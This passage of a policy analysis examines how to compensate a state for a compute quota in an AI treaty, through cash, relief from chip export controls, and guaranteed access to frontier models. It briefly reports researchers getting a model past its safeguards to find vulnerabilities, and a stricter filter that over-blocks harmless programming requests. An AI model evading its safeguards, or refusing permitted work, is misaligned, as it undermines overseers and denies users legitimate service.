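In a competitive rental market, prices should settle close to the cost of providing the service, including a normal return for investors. The net figure mostly measures the profits of companies that own chips. It can be near zero, as in the table's top row, even when compute is very valuable to the people who use it. For example, a hospital might pay $2 for an hour of computing that saves it $50 in staff time, and the calculation would leave out the hospital's $48 gain.

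This matters less for ozone-depleting chemicals because they had substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so the cost of switching covers most of what the country loses. Compute has only partial substitutes. A country with a smaller quota will have less AI unless better algorithms get more out of each chip, and an agreement might restrict those too, as MIRI's draft does.

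The effect on growth could be much larger than the rent, but nobody knows how large. In a $20 trillion economy, roughly the size of China's, extra compute would be worth $20 billion a year if it raised output by 0.1 percent and $200 billion if it raised output by 1 percent. Economists could currently defend either assumption, and governments would have reason to prefer the higher one if they were receiving compensation and the lower one if they were paying it.

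Military value is even harder to price because it has no market price. A government that thinks its ability to defend itself depends on 3 million H100-equivalents may want more than any fund could pay, and the payer can't check that valuation. An incremental-cost calculation can therefore set a sensible price for the commercial part of the loss, but the military part would need other inducements, most plausibly ones directly related to security.

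Cash can also erode the cap. It doesn't directly restore compute, but the recipient can spend it on chip factories or AI researchers. A payment of $24.9 billion a year would equal about 42 percent of the $59 billion a year that Beijing is preparing to spend on data centres. The ozone fund limits this risk by paying for specific conversions and closures. A compute fund could do the same, for example by paying off the loans on an unfinished data centre or converting it to ordinary cloud services, but the Chinese government could still redirect the money that the grant saved it.

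### How HFC-23 credits rewarded pollution

A payment can also encourage the activity it is meant to reduce. The best-known case involves HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave projects in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide or equivalent emissions they prevented. Governments and companies in richer countries bought these credits to meet their targets. HCFC-22 plants could earn credits by burning their HFC-23.

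A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a year and generates 3 percent as much HFC-23, or 300 tonnes, as a by-product. The CDM originally counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning 300 tonnes earned about 3.5 million credits, worth $35 million at $10 each. If the refrigerant sold for $2,000 a tonne, it would bring in only $20 million. Burning the gas cost very little. An owner who adjusted the process to halve the by-product would lose about $17.5 million a year, and an owner who made more refrigerant than anyone needed could earn additional credits.

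The rules addressed part of this danger by excluding newer plants, limiting credits to past production levels and capping the creditable by-product rate at 3 percent. But many plants could run well below 3 percent, so the cap left room for manipulation. Lambert Schneider, a researcher who examined the plants' monitoring data, found that some generated less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits than when they could. In 2011 the CDM's board lowered the creditable rate to 1 percent, which would cut the hypothetical plant's income from credits to $11.7 million and remove any gain from exceeding that rate. The European Union, the main market, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

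Ending the credits created another problem, because plants then had no commercial reason to burn the gas. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018), which had identified this risk in advance, reports that emissions were 62.5 percent in 2013, presumably as a share of the HFC-23 generated, and that a Chinese government programme to support producers helped reduce them to 2.2 percent by 2016. Plants too new to qualify for credits probably account for some of the 2013 figure. Still, a payer that buys restraint year by year should expect to lose it when the payments end, unless the recipient has by then made restraint a legal requirement.

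KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a discrepancy between the HFC-23 emissions that countries declare and estimates from atmospheric monitoring. Scientists can measure the gas in the air without relying on factories' reports. Hidden chips leave no comparable trace, although large data centres use a conspicuous amount of electricity.

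### Building data centres to raise the baseline

A compute fund that paid for forgone capacity would create a similar incentive. The amount forgone is the difference between a baseline and the quota, so a state can increase its payment by raising the baseline. At the net value calculated above, each additional million H100-equivalents in the baseline would add $8.3 billion a year to the payment. The hardware for a million units costs about $31 billion, so if the payments continued for more than about four years, a state could profit by buying chips before the count and never switching them on. It would profit sooner if it could sell them afterwards.

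Inflating a forecast is cheaper. A state that raised its projected holdings from 8 million to 10 million would gain $16.6 billion a year and would need only a more ambitious five-year plan to do so. Fearon's information problem makes such a claim hard to disprove.

The Multilateral Fund has two useful protections. First, it pays costs, while the CDM paid whatever price the credits fetched. A factory therefore has less to gain from creating a problem in order to be paid for solving it. Second, the Fund fixes quantities in advance. China's agreement on HCFC use set a starting point of 18,865 weighted tonnes, divided among six chemicals, and barred China from claiming more money for consumption above the agreed levels.

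A cut-off date in the past is a third protection, provided governments keep to it. The Fund originally refused to pay for factories built after July 1995. When the treaty's members accelerated the HCFC phase-out in 2007, they told the Fund's committee to change the rules on those newer factories, which held much of the capacity they now wanted to close. The change was sensible, but a state that expects negotiators to move the date again has a reason to keep building.

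### Four possible baselines

The choice of baseline can matter more than the price. Suppose the state with the smaller quota is allowed 5 million H100-equivalents. It now holds 4 million, has enough under construction or on order to reach 6 million, and forecasts 8 million. It has four times the other state's population, roughly the ratio between China and the United States, so dividing the 20 million cap equally per person would give it 16 million.

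| Baseline | Smaller state's baseline | Compute forgone | Net annual value at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present stock | 4 million | None | $0 |
| Planned stock | 6 million | 1 million | $8.3 billion |
| Forecast stock | 8 million | 3 million | $24.9 billion |
| Population share | 16 million | 11 million | $91 billion |

A state's current chip stock is the easiest baseline to verify because inspectors can count chips, although the governments must still decide who owns the chips in third countries. But this baseline would give the smaller state no compensation here, because its quota is larger than its current holdings. China would object to it for the same reason it would object to a freeze on present holdings.

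Counting planned stock gives a state some credit for growth. Inspectors can check building sites, power contracts and chip orders, but an announcement alone proves very little. A workable rule might count only projects on which the state had spent a substantial amount before the cut-off date.

Forecast stock comes closest to measuring what the smaller state would lose, because it estimates what the state would have had without the deal. It is also the easiest measure to inflate. An independent panel could produce the forecast, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panel does for funding needs, but it would have to predict export controls, Chinese chip production and the state of the AI market. A 20 percent error in a forecast of 8 million units would change the payment by $13.3 billion a year.

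Population share is almost impossible to manipulate and appeals to large, poorer countries. But it measures a claim to fairness rather than forgone compute, and the smaller state had no prospect of reaching 16 million. The Montreal Protocol uses population only to decide who may receive assistance. A developing country qualifies if its annual use of the main chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person, and the amount it receives depends on the cost of compliance.

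The most defensible basis for cash payments in a compute agreement is probably the compute a state had on a past date, plus projects on which it had already spent heavily. In the example, that would justify at most $8.3 billion a year, a third of what the smaller state would claim from its forecast. The state might well reject such an offer, and the payer could then add inducements such as lower tariffs. Because their value doesn't depend on the baseline, they would give the state no reason to build more data centres before its compute is counted.

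## Relief from chip export controls

The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports, citing former Biden administration officials, that at talks in Geneva in May 2024 Chinese negotiators tied progress on AI safety to unwinding American export controls. Washington could offer relief from these controls in return for a smaller Chinese quota. This would cost American taxpayers nothing, and American companies would profit. But it would largely compensate China with compute, so its effect on the cap depends heavily on the form of the relief.

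### Four forms of relief

Relief can add to China's stock of compute, to the flow of compute it rents, or to its capacity to produce more.

| Form of relief | What it adds to | What happens if the provider stops |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Stock | The recipient keeps the chips, which stay useful for perhaps five years |
| Remote use of chips abroad | Flow | Access ends at once, but the recipient keeps any model it has trained |
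| High-bandwidth memory | Stock of domestic chips, through a flow of parts | Production slows when stockpiles run out |
| Chipmaking equipment | Capacity to produce | The machines run until they need parts or servicing that the recipient can't supply |

Remote use is the easiest form of relief to reverse. If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in a foreign data centre, the owner can cut it off the same day. The company keeps whatever it trained before then, so an owner worried about a dangerous model would have to act before the training run finished.

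High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Chinese AI chips need it as much as American ones do. In December 2024, the United States added controls on this memory, aiming to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024). Suppose a Chinese chip needs eight stacks of memory and performs at 60 percent of an H100. Eight million more stacks would then let China complete a million chips, equivalent to 600,000 H100s, but only if a shortage of memory, rather than of processors, limits production.

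The US government would find it hard to tell which of these is true. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration estimated Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

Chipmaking equipment is the riskiest form of relief. Machines that add capacity for 500,000 H100-equivalents a year can produce 2.5 million in five years. Under a well-verified cap, the recipient couldn't use those chips beyond its quota, but it would be in a stronger position if it left the agreement. A state that holds 5 million H100-equivalents and can make 1 million a year needs three years to reach 8 million. The additional machines would cut that to two.

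The United States also can't deliver this kind of relief alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines. Congress is moving toward tighter controls. The Match Act, which the Senate has included in its annual defence bill, would require allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment restrictions more closely with American ones.

### How the controls changed in 2025 and 2026

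The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. The Trump administration still blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

On 8 December 2025, Trump went further, announcing that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The bureau now considers applications to sell such chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will reject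 them.

The rule rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 16,000. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau already checks memory bandwidth, which a quota based on arithmetic alone would miss.

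An exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. It must show that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from using the chips remotely.

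A day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips (Covington, another law firm, 2026). Taiwan makes most of these chips, and they must pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, so Washington appears to collect its fee through the duty.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China needed the consent of both governments, and Beijing was unenthusiastic. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that the White House AI adviser David Sacks said in January that China was "rejecting" the chip. The Korea Times reports that Chinese authorities later let a small number of technology companies buy capped quantities, and that the delay led Nvidia to take a $400 million charge for excess stock. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to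 Mediafax, citing Reuters.

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, about 2 percent of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. That sum would buy about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each, the H100 price used earlier. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the volume limit could permit as many as 2 million chips.

Nvidia then announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) links the halt to Beijing's restrictions on imports, which seems plausible given the earlier caps.

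### The November rule on overseas data centres

The day before Nvidia's announcement, the American government restricted remote use of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply these chips to any data centre in the world that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, but American companies can avoid this requirement by filing reports.

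"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. Running at half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group that shares work over a network. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres without triggering it. Those chips would be useful for serving customers but much less useful for a single large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange data.

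The rule treats a data centre's later change of use as a new transfer. If an operator in Europe buys chips for local customers and then rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it needs American permission at that point. It doesn't need permission if a Chinese company uses the chips only to recommend products or videos. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction seems to limit even this exemption to 90 days.

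How long the rule will last is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls. It also notes that the bureau had supported a bill giving it the power to control such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. If a court struck the rule down, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad much more freely, and Washington would have little remote access left to offer as compensation.

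The rule does give Washington something to trade, since it can now license access that Chinese companies previously bought without a licence. But Beijing may not regard regaining access it had until November 2026 as compensation. If Beijing did accept this as compensation, Washington would have a reason to impose more controls before negotiations so that it could trade their removal, much as a state with a smaller quota has a reason to build more data centres before the count.

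### What a million H200s do to the cap

In the earlier example, the larger state gets 15 million H100-equivalents and the smaller state gets 5 million, which is 3 million fewer than it would have had without a deal. Suppose the larger state licenses a million H200s and the treaty counts each as one H100-equivalent.

| Arrangement | Compute available, larger to smaller | Erosion ratio |
|---|---|---|
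| No relief | 15 : 5 | 0 |
| A million H200s on top of the quota | 15 : 6 | 0.33 |
| A million H200s within the quota, with all displaced domestic chips retired | 15 : 5 | 0 |
| A million H200s within the quota, with half the displaced capacity retired | 15 : 5.5 | 0.17 |
| A million chips rented from the larger state's quota and not counted for the smaller state | 14 : 6 | 0.33 while the rental lasts |

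Chips allowed on top of the quota restore a third of what the smaller state gave up. They also raise its total to 6 million, the level at which, in an earlier hypothetical, it gained the capability the larger state feared most. Renting has the same erosion ratio but narrows the gap more, because the larger state loses the use of the chips its rival rents. A treaty can prevent this by counting rented chips toward the user's quota.

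Within the quota, a million H200s would displace about 1.67 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, if an H200 counts as one H100 and a 910C as 60 percent of one. Inspectors would need to record the serial numbers of the displaced chips and watch them being destroyed, or at least moved to a sealed store. They would also have to monitor the factories, which could otherwise make replacements and send them to an undeclared site.

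The conversion rate creates a subtler problem. Phillips-Robins and Tan say that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C, which would make the 910C worth 76 percent of an H200, whereas DeepSeek's rating is 60 percent. If the treaty used the 76 percent figure, China would have to retire only 1.32 million Ascends to make room for a million H200s. If the Ascends really performed at 60 percent, China would lose 790,000 H100-equivalents and gain a million. The exchange would appear even under the treaty, but China would have a net gain of 210,000 H100-equivalents, for an erosion ratio of 0.07. This gain is modest, but the same error would recur with every exchange.

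A state below its quota does not have to retire any chips. If it holds 4 million H100-equivalents, importing a million H200s brings it to its limit of 5 million immediately, while its own factories might have needed another year. The final ratio is still 15 to 5, so the larger state loses only the extra time before the smaller one reaches its quota. Whether that matters depends on how soon the larger state expects dangerous systems to arrive.

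The January rule offers no comparable protection, because it ties Chinese purchases of each product to American purchases of the same product and does not account for how much compute China already has. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate the current American advantage in compute at between nine and twelve to one. If the United States held 20 million H100-equivalents and China 2 million, delivering 2 million H200s to China would cut the advantage from ten to one to five to one. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest keeping the ratio at around eight or nine to one. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever it falls below ten to one.

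Both proposals would work much like a unilateral US compute cap. But they depend on estimates of Chinese compute, and a wrong estimate could lead Washington to approve excessive sales for a year. A treaty with inspections would give American officials a much better count. China would have more reason to cooperate with the count if it led to licences, but under Moolenaar's rule China's own progress would end its access to American chips.

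### Do chip sales preserve dependence or close the gap?

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to do extra work to move it to Huawei's, and every Nvidia sale deprives Huawei of revenue it could spend on developing better chips. If China depended on American technology, it would also have more to lose by breaking an agreement.

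Opponents argue that the H200, though two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, is still better than anything China makes. It has more processing power than the 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. With enough of them, Chinese developers might train models that compete with American ones, and the chips could also run military systems and intelligence analysis.

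Events since January count against the dependence argument. Beijing has kept purchases low enough to protect its own chip makers, which suggests that it sees the danger of dependence and will allow imports mainly to fill gaps. In that case, American chips add to Chinese capacity without replacing much Huawei production, so exporting them causes more of the erosion and less of the dependence.

Under a binding quota, every chip China imported after reaching its limit would replace a domestic one, so sales would take customers from Huawei without increasing China's total compute. This is the safest way for Washington to sell chips, but also the one Beijing would like least.

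Even then, withholding finished chips is only a weak threat. Suppose a million of China's 5 million units are American, and those million wear out evenly over five years. If Washington stops selling, China loses 200,000 units in the first year, or 4 percent of its quota, and its own factories may be able to replace them. If China instead rents the million units abroad, a cutoff removes all of them at once.

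### What relief is worth to Beijing

Chinese companies want American chips, but Beijing's interest seems to have declined. Export controls barely came up at the September 2026 summit, and neither government mentioned them in its summary. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, found this strange because Xi had regularly raised them with Biden. He attributes the change mainly to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry.

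The research firm TrendForce expects Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to have 21 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 percent in 2025. This decline is only a rough guide to what relief is worth, since foreign suppliers lost sales partly because Washington banned their best products and Beijing limited purchases of the rest. Their share might recover if both governments eased these restrictions. But Chinese suppliers are taking over a market that American companies hoped to keep, and China will probably offer less restraint in exchange for relief each year that this continues.

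Relief within the quota would still have some value. The buyer would get better memory and more mature software, and may save money. At $31,000 a chip, a 25 percent charge comes to $7,750, or $7.75 billion on a million chips. Washington could waive the charge as part of a deal. This would give China some of the benefit of a cash payment without adding compute beyond the quota or requiring Congress to vote for a transfer to China. However, Nvidia might keep part of the saving by raising its price.

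The offer has to be credible as well as valuable. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington blocked the H20, allowed it again for a share of the revenue, opened sales of the H200 and then restricted remote use. It also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a never-enforced worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. If Beijing thinks there is an 80 percent chance each year that Washington will keep granting licences, and that a cancellation is permanent, it should expect about 2.7 years of deliveries from a five-year promise. That is 54 percent of the promised value, below the 75 percent that the smaller state needed in the earlier example.

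In September, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had taken all export controls "that are national security issues" off the table in the trade talks. Washington was evidently unwilling to relax these controls in return for ordinary commercial concessions. This doesn't rule out relief in return for a compute cap, which would itself be a national security agreement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks strong domestic opposition makes both governments reluctant to acknowledge any progress on the issue, since it could look like a concession.

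Trump added to the confusion in Shenzhen in November, three days after his administration tightened the controls. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* quoted him as saying that he would allow sales of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in "two years or three years", when Nvidia would have something better. His term ends in January 2029, so most of the period in which he suggested sales could start falls after he leaves office. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren have brought the AI Overwatch Act, a bill against Blackwell sales, into the final negotiations over the annual defence package. If Congress passes it, a president may no longer be able to offer these chips on his own authority.

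The remark also shows a problem with tying relief to a chip's age. If Washington releases each generation only after a better one has replaced it, China always receives chips that have lost much of their value. A treaty could instead promise a fixed number of H100-equivalents within the quota and let the buyer choose among approved models. China would then benefit from later improvements in cost and energy use, but inspectors would have to make sure the conversion rates kept up with new chips.

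### Making relief conditional

Washington could reduce the danger of selling finished chips if it could check their location or disable them after a breach. The January rule mostly relies on laboratory tests before export and on the buyer's own security.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres, because the signal had to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, couldn't reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

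This method is better at detecting smuggling between countries than at policing chips that China owns legally. Network delays make the result imprecise, so the method might not distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city. It also can't identify the user or the purpose of the computation. If someone extracts the secret key, another device near the server can respond in the chip's place.

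On-chip licensing gives the provider more control. The chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence, which might last 90 days or cover a fixed number of operations. If the recipient broke the agreement, the provider would refuse to renew the licences. With 90-day licences, the million H200s in the example would stop within three months, and the ratio would return from 15:6 to 15:5.

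The chip has to enforce the licence against an owner who physically holds it and, in this case, has the resources of a large state. The owner's engineers might alter the chip's software, feed it a false time or open it to bypass the check. A single method that worked on all H200s would unlock the whole million. Governments can't rely on a software update to add strong protection to chips that lack the necessary hardware, so the controls would suit future sales better than chips already in China.

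Conditional chips are also less attractive to the recipient. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, which the company denied installing. A treaty that openly gave Washington an off switch would confirm the regulators' fear, and Beijing would have to expect Washington to use the switch in a dispute over Taiwan or trade.

One way to reduce that fear is to divide control of the licence. Washington, Beijing and an independent inspectorate could each hold a key, and any two keys could renew it. Washington then couldn't shut down the chips alone, because Beijing and the inspectors could renew the licence without it. If the inspectors found a breach, they and Washington could let the licence lapse by withholding their keys. Beijing would still have to trust the inspectors and be confident that the chips contained no hidden switch.

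Until such chips exist, remote use is a more practical form of conditional relief. The data centre's owner can limit the number of chips, keep records and end access without new hardware. American rules now allow for this to some extent. Katten notes that the bureau will review applications for remote access case by case, while it still presumes denial for direct sales to China except for H200-class and weaker chips. Washington could license data centres in third countries to serve Chinese customers and count the rented chips against China's quota. It could easily reverse this, which makes the arrangement safer for the United States but less reliable for China. A mix of owned and rented chips within the quota could limit the damage to either side if the other broke its promise.

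## Guaranteed access to frontier models

Instead of chips, the United States could offer China access to its best AI models, most simply over the internet. American officials could supervise the service and end it if China broke the agreement. But China would have to worry that the US might end it for other reasons. In June 2026, the US government ordered a halt to foreigners' use of two leading models with almost no warning.

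### What a guarantee would have to specify

The agreement would have to specify which models it covers and how soon after release access begins. If American developers released a new generation every six months, a right to models three generations old would leave Chinese users a year and a half behind. The agreement would also have to define "release". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in June an American developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. If the waiting period began only at general launch, Washington could lengthen China's wait by keeping a model in a restricted preview.

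The volume of access is hard to fix because models differ in how much computation they need to read or write each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If one H100-equivalent generates 1,000 tokens a second, the 600,000 units of model access in the earlier example would produce about 52 trillion tokens a day, or 37,000 for each person in China. If the next model needed four times as much computation per token, the provider would need four times as much compute to meet a guarantee fixed in tokens, while a guarantee fixed in compute would give the recipient a quarter of the tokens. The price could match what American customers pay. The agreement would also need a minimum speed, because a provider can slow a service down or limit how many copies of a model run at once. A hospital, for example, would get little use from a large monthly allowance if each reply took an hour.

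The parties would also need to agree on who may use the models and for what. A civilian university may also do military research, and a general model that helps with its chemistry teaching could also help with weapons. The provider could instead offer narrow models, such as one that only reads medical scans. These are easier to test and harder to misuse, but worth much less.

Providers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the dangerous requests the models don't refuse. If an agreement didn't cover refusals, a provider could block enough legitimate requests to remove most of the service's value without formally ending it. To prevent this, both sides might, for example, agree on a set of ordinary medical and engineering tasks that the model must complete at least 95 percent of the time.

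Monitoring conflicts with confidentiality. Anthropic, a leading American developer, keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If a Chinese bank used the model on the same terms, an American company would always hold the bank's last 30 days of data. With less monitoring, the provider would be less likely to notice if a permitted user were using the model for something else.

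### Three ways to deliver access

| Form | Who can stop it | What the recipient keeps | Main risk to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run from the provider's territory | The provider, within hours | Past answers | Misuse before the cut-off |
| Sealed deployment on the recipient's territory | The provider, when digital keys expire | The machines, but no readable copy of the model | Theft of the model |
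| Transfer of model weights | Nobody | The whole model | Permanent loss of control |

In a sealed deployment, the provider encrypts the weights and sends them to a data centre in China. Before the model can run, a chip there sends the provider a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded. If the software matches the approved version, the provider returns a key that decrypts the weights inside a protected part of the chip, where the data centre's staff can't read them. The key might expire after 30 days. Prompts stay in China, which solves much of the confidentiality problem. However, the provider sees only the records that the sealed system sends back.

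The seal has the same weakness as on-chip licences, because Chinese engineers would have physical access to the machines. Breaking the seal would be more serious than breaking a licence, because they would gain the model permanently instead of the use of some chips.

As with rented chips, Beijing can rely less on hosted access to a model because Washington can easily withdraw it, but such access can still be worth more than the model's weights. If a model loses half its value each year as better ones appear, weights delivered today are worth about 1.9 years' use of an up-to-date model over five years. A hosted service with an 80 percent chance of surviving each year is worth 2.7 years, by the calculation used earlier for chip licences. The two are equal when the annual chance is about 70 percent, and a government that expects a lower chance should prefer the weights. Beijing could also improve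 the weights through its own research and remove the model's refusals, which is why the provider would be most reluctant to hand them over.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

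Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and didn't explain the security concern. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The letter applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

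The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government never published a detailed case of its own.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter filter. Anthropic admits that the filter blocks harmless programming requests more often than before and passes them to an older model.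 The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. Anthropic says the government lifted the controls on both models, but it was still negotiating wider access for its international partners. Two weeks later, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) said the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

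### What the suspension implies for a treaty

Eighteen days is about 5 percent of a year, so the direct loss was small. The way access was suspended is more worrying for a state considering a guarantee. A contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped, because the company had to obey the order. A promise to treat China as well as other countries wouldn't have helped either, since America's allies also lost access.

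Established legal practice offered little protection either. Mayer Brown points out that the order departed from the Bureau of Industry and Security's long-standing advice that remote use falls outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the government had the authority it claimed. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, yet he applied it to foreigners everywhere. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

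A treaty would therefore have to bind the US government as well as the companies. It could require written reasons for any suspension, limit how long emergency suspensions last and send longer ones to a joint panel. It could also require the provider to keep the previous model running, as Anthropic did in June. Washington would give up some freedom to act in a real emergency, and might insist on a national security exception. If Washington alone decided when the exception applied, the guarantee would depend mostly on US goodwill.

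The quick restoration is some evidence that access is safer than it looks. A suspension that hits every customer of a large American company creates strong pressure to end it. A suspension aimed only at China would create much less, and is becoming easier to impose. Since 12 November, Anthropic has tied eligibility to a user's location and a company's ownership, with identity checks in some cases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A provider with such checks could cut off Chinese users and leave everyone else connected.

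### Restrictions already in force

A guarantee would have to reverse the providers' policies. Anthropic doesn't serve China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* justifies this partly by the risk that these companies will use its models to advance their own AI development. RTÉ reports that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, though some people reach American chatbots by disguising their location. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports that Ant Group and ByteDance got access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through overseas entities and cloud services.

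Washington can stop a company from serving China much more easily than it can force one to. To guarantee access, it would probably have to buy the capacity itself and offer it to China, or pay the companies enough to change their policies. Political conditions are also unfavorable. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier Mythos model, and they quote Paul Triolo as calling such access "politically radioactive" now. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep it off the agenda of the AI dialogue.

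China restricts foreign models too. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of services that are open to the public and could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures also ban content that incites subversion of the state and direct the internet regulator to act against foreign services that break the rules. An American company serving the Chinese public would have to censor its model to comply. The measures don't cover organisations that use AI internally, so hospitals and factories would be easier to serve, but separate laws restrict sending important or personal data abroad. Beijing would have to waive some of these rules for a hosted service or insist on a sealed deployment.

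### How far access can replace compute

Access to models best replaces compute in ordinary economic use. A factory can schedule deliveries with a model that runs on another country's chips. Access is less useful to researchers testing new ways to build AI models, because they need to train models and change their weights. An army is unlikely to send its plans to a server controlled by its most likely opponent. A government that runs its hospitals on a foreign model becomes dependent in a way it wouldn't be if it owned the chips.

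In the running example, the smaller state's loss from the quota is 60. Suppose 25 of this is economic, 20 is lost independent research, and 15 is lost military strength and control over its own systems. Even unlimited access could make up only the economic loss. If the state expects to receive 54 percent of a five-year promise, as in the calculation above, access is worth 13.5 to it, and other inducements must cover the remaining 46.5.

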